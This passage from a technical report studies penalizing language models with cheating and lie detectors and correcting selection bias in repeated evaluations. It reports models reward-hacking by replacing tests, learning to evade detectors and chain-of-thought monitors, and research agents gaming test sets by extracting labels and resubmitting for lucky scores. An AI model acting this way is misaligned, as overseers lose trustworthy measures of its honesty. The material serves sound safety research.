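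A graded penalty is risky with a noisy detector because it also responds to differences between honest answers. Suppose honest answers' scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 for reasons unrelated to cheating. A penalty weight of 6 turns that into a standard deviation of 1.2 points in a reward where a correct solution earns 3 points, so the model can gain reward by lowering its detector score instead of solving the problem. A thresholded penalty ignores variation below the cutoff. Jiang and colleagues used a graded penalty at ten times the reward for passing and report no such failure, probably because their detectors gave honest answers consistently low scores.

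Dropping flagged answers prevented any distortion of the probe's readings, but some runs still cheated in ways that the probe had missed from the start. With the judge, dropping had no advantage over a penalty. Even when Wong and colleagues dropped every answer that the true labels marked as cheating, four of ten runs ended in cheating. The labels didn't count an attempt to replace the tests as cheating if it failed, or if the solution was also correct. These attempts stayed in the training data, and no penalty discouraged them. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend dropping answers only when using a probe with a sensitive threshold.

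Jiang and colleagues found the same problem with labels when they built their detectors. On problems where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful cheats were poor at recognizing cheating attempts in general, and often scored them as less likely to be cheating than honest work. A team training a lie detector should likewise label an attempted deception as deception, even if nobody would have believed it.

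### Whether a safe middle range exists

A penalty has to be large enough that honesty earns more reward than dishonesty, but small enough that the detector's errors don't outweigh the main task. Whether any weight meets both conditions depends mostly on the detector. For Jiang and colleagues' main monitor, every weight they tried from 2 to 10 worked. For Wong and colleagues' probe, honesty began to earn more than dishonesty when the penalty was about 1.6 times the reward for a correct solution, and graded penalties were already ruining runs at 2 times that reward.

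You can't tell from a detector's accuracy before training how much weight it can be given before the model learns to evade it. Jiang and colleagues also tried a detector that uses only word statistics from the finished code, with λ = 10. At first, it scored a cheating solution above an honest one 96% of the time. By step 240, this had fallen to 14%, and cheating was back to 46% of passing solutions. The activation monitor, which played no part in that run, still flagged 96% of the cheats. The model had learned to evade the word-statistics detector, whereas training against the activation monitor at the same weight had stopped the cheating.

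Developers can also reduce the incentive to cheat, which lowers G so that a lighter penalty is enough. When Wong and colleagues used easier programming problems, which the untrained model solved 49% of the time instead of 20%, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%. Doubling the length of training barely changed the result, so the easier problems hadn't just delayed the cheating. The honesty team could get a similar benefit by changing how raters score answers, so that an undetected lie no longer scores higher than the truth.

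Wong and colleagues then combined several improvements in the other two settings. They used easier questions and more sensitive thresholds, dropped flagged answers when the monitor was a probe, and in the biography setting also used a more capable judge. In the medical chat, both monitors reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography setting, the improved judge reduced invention by 86 points, but the probe reduced it by only 9. That probe had caught 68% of the known cases before training, but it caught only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

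According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) reports that high enough KL and detector penalties also produced honest models in a coding setting.

A detector can get worse even while the model appears honest. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, with a very sensitive probe, the model never cheated. Yet the probe's detection rate on a stored set of cheating answers, measured using the trained model's activations, fell from 89% to 48%. If the model had started cheating later, the probe would have missed about half of it. The honesty team should keep a set of known lies and rerun the detector on them at every checkpoint. It could also run the detector on a frozen copy of the original model, as Cundy and Gleave did. Training can't alter that copy's activations, but the model being trained can still learn to write lies that the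 detector misses.

### The case for never training on a detector

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes this argument and cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. In that experiment, a model kept cheating, but its cheating was no longer obvious to a monitor that read its chain of thought and not its actions.

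Matt MacDermott gives a numerical example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. Suppose 10% of training recipes produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Suppose a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass. If developers penalize failure during training, misaligned models will learn to pass, and a model that passes is still about 10% likely to be aligned. If they instead save the test until the end and discard every model that fails, a model that passes is 50% likely to be aligned.

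The second strategy is expensive. Only 18% of models pass, so developers would need five or six complete training runs on average. It also needs a good test and a reasonable supply of aligned models. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. One commenter points out that training recipes probably succeed or fail together, in which case trying another helps less.

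MacDermott's case against penalties depends on evasion being trivially easy. Evading the word-statistics detector was trivially easy, but training with Cundy and Gleave's best detectors or Jiang and colleagues' activation monitor made models more honest. A developer therefore needs to know how strongly training favours honesty over evasion.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor* turns this into a formula. Before training against the monitor, a model is aligned with probability A, a schemer that the monitor can detect with probability W, and a schemer that it can't detect with probability S. Training removes the detectable schemers and multiplies the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers by R. The probability of an undetectable schemer becomes S/(S + R·A), which is no higher than before only if

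R ≥ 1 + W/A.

For example, if A is 30%, W is 60% and S is 10%, R has to be at least 3. If training favours neither outcome, so that R = 1, the chance of an aligned model rises from 30% to 75%, but the chance of an undetectable schemer rises from 10% to 25%. That could help a developer who has to rely on the model anyway, but hurt one who could have caught the detectable schemers and refused to deploy them. The formula also implies that developers should be more reluctant to train against a monitor that flags many different versions of a model, because W is then large.

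Nobody has a reliable way to measure R. The post suggests training against some monitors and testing with others whose errors are unrelated. A commenter replies that there aren't yet enough such monitors, and that training against a monitor ruins it as a measuring device while giving developers a reason to claim success. The second point is the most convincing objection to limited use, because a small penalty can do the same damage more slowly.

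### The case for studying limited use

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda questions how much developers would lose by using a lie detector in training. Nanda doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and thinks it is unclear whether tools that read a model's internals are useful as a final test at all. If they aren't, keeping them out of training protects very little.

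Nanda also thinks how developers use a detector matters. Retraining a probe every hundred steps, for example, puts pressure on the model to become hard to probe in general. If the probe stays frozen, developers may be able to train a new one afterwards that works.

Experiments by Wong and colleagues, including Nanda, give some support to this hope. The distortion was concentrated in the layer the probe read and one nearby layer, and probes on more distant layers were not weakened. But judges not used in training lost much of their accuracy along with the training judge. Damage may therefore spread further between judges that read the same text than between probes at different depths, though these results come from one small model.

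One critic, commenting on Nanda's post, expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide misbehaviour, and calls this an inverted burden of proof. Nanda replies that other researchers could easily run that test, and that finding out how dangerous the practice is should be a high priority. Both points seem right, and they favour publishing experiments on small models before anyone uses the method on advanced ones.

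Several different detectors may be much harder to evade than one. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that trained a model to insert flaws in code without alerting monitors. Reasoning helped the model evade a monitor of its output or a monitor of its reasoning, but not both at once. But each detector used in training leaves one fewer for checking the trained model.

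Whether to train against a detector also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. In a reply under *When should we train against a scheming monitor*, one commenter defends training on flagged examples of frequent but individually minor failures, because developers learn little from seeing the same failure again. The honesty team's problem partly fits this description, since its model often denies incidents. People can check those denials against the internal notes, so the team could reasonably try a thresholded penalty while keeping a different type of detector in reserve. If detector results instead suggested that the model was planning to deceive its developers, a penalty could remove the only visible sign of the problem, and the team would do better to investigate and not deploy the model.

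## Counting the selection done by repeated experiments

A team that trains with a detector penalty is unlikely to find the right settings on its first attempt. It might try five penalty weights, four KL coefficients and five random seeds, then keep the model with the best held-out honesty score. This is best-of-100 selection among complete training runs, and limiting optimization within each run doesn't limit this selection.

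The selected model still satisfies a KL budget, for example, because every candidate did. But even a small budget allows a rare failure to become common, and if that failure raises the held-out score, choosing by that score selects the runs where it became common. Suppose one recipe in 500 produces a model that gets the top score because its lies get past the held-out judge. A team that tries 10 recipes has a 2% chance of choosing such a model, and a team that tries 1,000 has about an 86% chance. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) makes the same point about AI research agents, since taking the best of many research runs favours the rare ones whose score overstates their quality.

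The team also optimizes the held-out measure itself whenever it uses the measure to decide which model to keep or what to try next.

### How much the winner's score is inflated

Choosing the best of many recipes inflates the winner's score, just as choosing the best checkpoint does, but there are far more recipes to choose from. Suppose 1,000 recipes all produce models that are honest 88% of the time, and the team measures each model with a standard error of 2 points, which takes about 260 questions. The largest of 1,000 normally distributed errors averages 3.24 standard errors, so the winner looks about 6.5 points more honest than it is. On new questions, its score falls to about 88%.

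If the recipes really differ, selection helps, but by less than it seems to. When their true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner looks 7.2 points better than the average recipe but is actually about 1.4 points better.

### Russo and Zou's bound

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, limit this bias for any way of choosing. Let φᵢ be the measured score of recipe i, μᵢ the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions, and T the recipe that the team picks. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

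|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ · √(2 · I(T; φ)).

I(T; φ) is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice T and the measured scores φ. If the team chooses before seeing any scores, I(T; φ) is zero and the choice adds no bias. If the team picks the highest-scoring of m equally good recipes with independent errors, I(T; φ) is ln m.

The proof uses the same inequality that limited the gain from a KL budget earlier. Learning that the team picked recipe i changes the probability distribution of that recipe's measured score. If the new distribution has a KL divergence of D nats from the old one, its average is at most σ√(2D) higher. Averaged over the recipes the team might pick, D is at most I(T; φ), which gives the bound. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* traces its own square-root law for KL budgets to this result.

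With a standard error of 2 points, the bound is fairly close to the real inflation.

| Equally safe recipes | Information used | Average inflation | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 nats | 3.1 points | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 4.6 nats | 5.0 points | 6.1 points |
| 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 6.5 points | 7.4 points |
| 10,000 | 9.2 nats | 7.7 points | 8.6 points |

A team can also use less information by picking at random from the top 50 of 1,000 recipes, as a quantilizer would. This uses ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and lowers the average inflation to 4.1 points. If one recipe is far better than the rest, nearly any sample of questions leads to the same choice, so the information and the bias are both small.

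### How many looks a held-out set allows

To guarantee a bias of at most b, the team must keep the information it uses below b²/(2σ²). With a standard error of 2 points and a bias limit of 1 point, that threshold is 0.125 nats. Picking the better-scoring of two equally good recipes uses 0.69 nats and inflates the winner's score by 1.1 points on average.

Using more questions greatly reduces the bias. About 14,600 questions would keep it below 1 point for 1,000 recipes, and only a third more would be enough for 10,000 recipes.

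These figures assume the team wrote its list of recipes in advance. In practice, people and agents design the next recipe after seeing the last score, and Russo and Zou show that the information from successive looks at the scores adds up. An agent could test hundreds of tweaks that have no real effect, keep each one that happened to raise the score, and combine them, which would accumulate the lucky errors. With exact scores, the error after k looks can grow in proportion to √k. If the evaluator adds a suitable amount of random noise to each score, the error grows no faster than the fourth root of k. For 10,000 looks, the square root is 100 and the fourth root is 10.

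A noisy answer uses at most ½ · ln(1 + s) nats, where s is the variance of the score's own error divided by the variance of the added noise. With 4,200 questions the standard error is about 0.5 points, and a bias limit of 1 point allows 2 nats in total. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points would allow 5 looks. Raising it to 1.5 points would allow 37, but the team would learn less from each.

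### The reusable holdout

The team can stretch its budget further by adding noise only when it needs to. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe an algorithm called Thresholdout that does this. The honesty team would divide its questions into an open set, which it can use freely, and a locked set that only a program can read. For each new model:

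1. The team scores the model on the open set.
2. The program scores it on the locked set and compares the two results, using a slightly randomized threshold of, say, 3 points.
3. If the scores differ by less than the threshold, the program only confirms that they agree.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the locked score with random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering, and the team needs a new locked set.

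Each confirmation reveals very little about the locked questions, so the team can request many confirmations. With n locked questions, the number of models it can check grows exponentially in n, provided that the number of times the open score proves misleading grows no faster than n². These are growth rates, so a team with 2,000 questions can't use them to work out exactly how many checks it can make. The guarantee also assumes that the questions are independent draws from one source. A thousand rewordings of 50 incidents would not meet that assumption.

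### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler method for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit many models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The evaluator sets a margin, such as 2 points, and records the lowest error rate so far.

1. It measures the new model's error rate on the held-out set.
2. If this is lower than the record by more than the margin, it rounds the new rate to the nearest multiple of the margin, makes that the record and returns it.
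3. Otherwise it returns the old record.

Suppose the record is 12%. A model with an error rate of 11% gets the answer 12%. One with 9.3% gets 10%, which becomes the new record, and a later model with 8.5% also gets 10%.

The method works because it limits how many times the record can improve. With a margin of 2 points, the record can fall at most about 50 times, however many models the team submits. Everything the team has learned from the held-out set therefore fits in a short list of when the record fell and to what value. The number of possible lists is small enough that a large held-out set is unlikely to give a misleading score for any model those lists could lead the team to submit.

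With k submissions and n questions, the Ladder's error in the record is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with √k. For 5,000 questions, going from a thousand submissions to a million raises the Ladder's bound by 13%. The ordinary leaderboard's error can grow about 32-fold, unless it first reaches the maximum the scale allows.

Several agents should share one Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of separate accounts, so nine agents with nine Ladders would need about nine times as many questions as nine agents sharing one.

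The coarse feedback may do little to reduce performance. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave AI research agents a stricter version that returned one bit indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. On unseen data from eight machine-learning tasks, these agents matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw full scores. On the five classification tasks, validation scores differed from scores on unseen data by at most 1.9 points.

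The Ladder returns the same number whether the held-out score plateaus or collapses, so a team that also uses the held-out set to decide when to stop training can't use a rule that waits for successive declines. It can use a patience rule, which depends only on whether there is a new best score.

### Chance errors and flawed measures

Both methods protect against recipes that overfit one sample of questions, but not against a judge that is wrong about the whole population of questions. In the earlier example with correlated judges, the held-out judge's pass rate rose by four points while the model became less honest. With a margin of 2 points, the Ladder would record this as an improvement, because the pass rate did rise by more than the margin. Thresholdout would confirm that the open and locked scores agree, because the judge makes the same mistakes on both sets.

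This problem could get worse as AI agents take over more of the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make related mistakes. A large body of their results could then look like independent confirmation and persuade people that a badly misaligned model is safe, even if no agent intended to mislead anyone.

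### AI agents that search for alignment methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine Claude agents working on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A method's score was the share it closed of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

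Later checks gave mixed results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, found on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training systems, the 0.5-point gain was within the noise. The result on mathematics shows that the high score was not mainly luck. The failures elsewhere seem to come more from the methods' dependence on features of particular data and models, which neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder would have detected.

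The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test set in effect became a validation set. Some tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next generation. Some extracted correct labels by submitting both possible answers to a question and seeing which raised the score. A Ladder with a margin would make this much harder, because one answer barely changes the score. Limiting submissions did little to stop the cheating, because the agents budgeted them carefully. The cheating stopped only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Other agents found shortcuts that also worked on the held-out questions, such as choosing the most common answer to a mathematics problem, which was usually correct.

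Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, separated selection from testing more carefully. Agents searched for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, optimizing a combined score on three to five benchmarks for each failure. The researchers then used a benchmark the agents never saw to choose among the leading methods, and used an automated audit called Petri only for testing. In the audit, one model invents scenarios to draw out misbehaviour and rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every audit.

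The last part of the search may also have achieved little, since reaching the middle of the ranking brought nearly all the benefit in the audits. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 (lower is safer), compared with 5.4 for a method from the middle of the ranking and 5.7 for the winner. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1 respectively. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, and they can't tell whether the gains stopped or continued too slowly to detect. They also note that the winner's benchmark score is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150. If all 150 methods were equally good, that bias would be about 2.6 standard errors.

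When the agents had only one benchmark to optimize, the gains mostly did not carry over to other benchmarks. One method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on one prompt-injection benchmark, but on two others it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. Using several benchmarks with different flaws therefore seems to protect against a kind of failure that adding more questions of the same type would not.

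A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score. Averaging a model's repeated scores, instead of keeping the highest, removes the incentive to resubmit.

Pure overfitting to a sample happens, especially when the sample is tiny. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent used results from six models to look for ways to predict a model's score on a full benchmark from 32 of the benchmark's tasks. Over 34 attempts, the error on those six models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

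With more data and ordinary instructions, Bertran and colleagues saw little overfitting. They suggest that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room to fit the quirks of a particular sample. When they told agents to maximize the validation score above all else and let them read the validation examples, 38 of 102 checkpoints scored over 10% better on those examples than on unseen data. A fresh agent then tried to rebuild each model from a description of at most 128 tokens, without the validation data. It fell short of the original validation score for all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but for only 6 of the other 64. An honesty team could check its winning recipe in the same way, though a recipe that teaches a model to fool the judge might well be rebuilt perfectly and so pass the check.

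### A record of total selection

The honesty team can keep a log with one line for each time it checks a held-out measure. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an agent that recorded the change, the hypothesis and the score for each of its 15 experiments. Its early tests used only 50 questions, with a standard error of 7 points, and produced an apparent gain that disappeared on the full set of 541. The team should also record the question set, the number of questions, the kind of feedback and the decision that followed. The log should include abandoned runs, extra seeds, checkpoints and repeated measurements.

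From the log, the team can fill in a short summary. This one assumes 40 recipes with eight checkpoints each, and honesty near 88%.

| Stage | Candidates | Questions | Standard error | Bound on inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 320 | 1,000 | 1.0 point | 3.5 points |
| Shortlist | 5 | 2,000 new | 0.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Final check | 1 | 500 new | 1.5 points | none from selection |

The bound in each row is σ · √(2 ln m) for m candidates. It holds even when the candidates' errors are correlated, which happens when every checkpoint answers the same questions. If the team designed later recipes in response to earlier scores, the bound can be too low for the search, so the published figure should come from the final check. If the winner beats the reference policy by only 3 points in the search, selection alone could explain the lead.

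Using separate question sets for the search and the final choice is worthwhile. *AIRA_2* (2026), on agents that enter machine-learning competitions, cites experiments in which choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. It attributes the gap partly to using one validation set for both purposes.

The summary also needs to account for errors in the judge, which the bound doesn't cover. The team can record how many of the winner's passing answers people checked against the internal notes, and how many of those were lies. If the final check fails and the team goes back to searching, the next winner needs new questions, because the original 500 have already influenced a decision.
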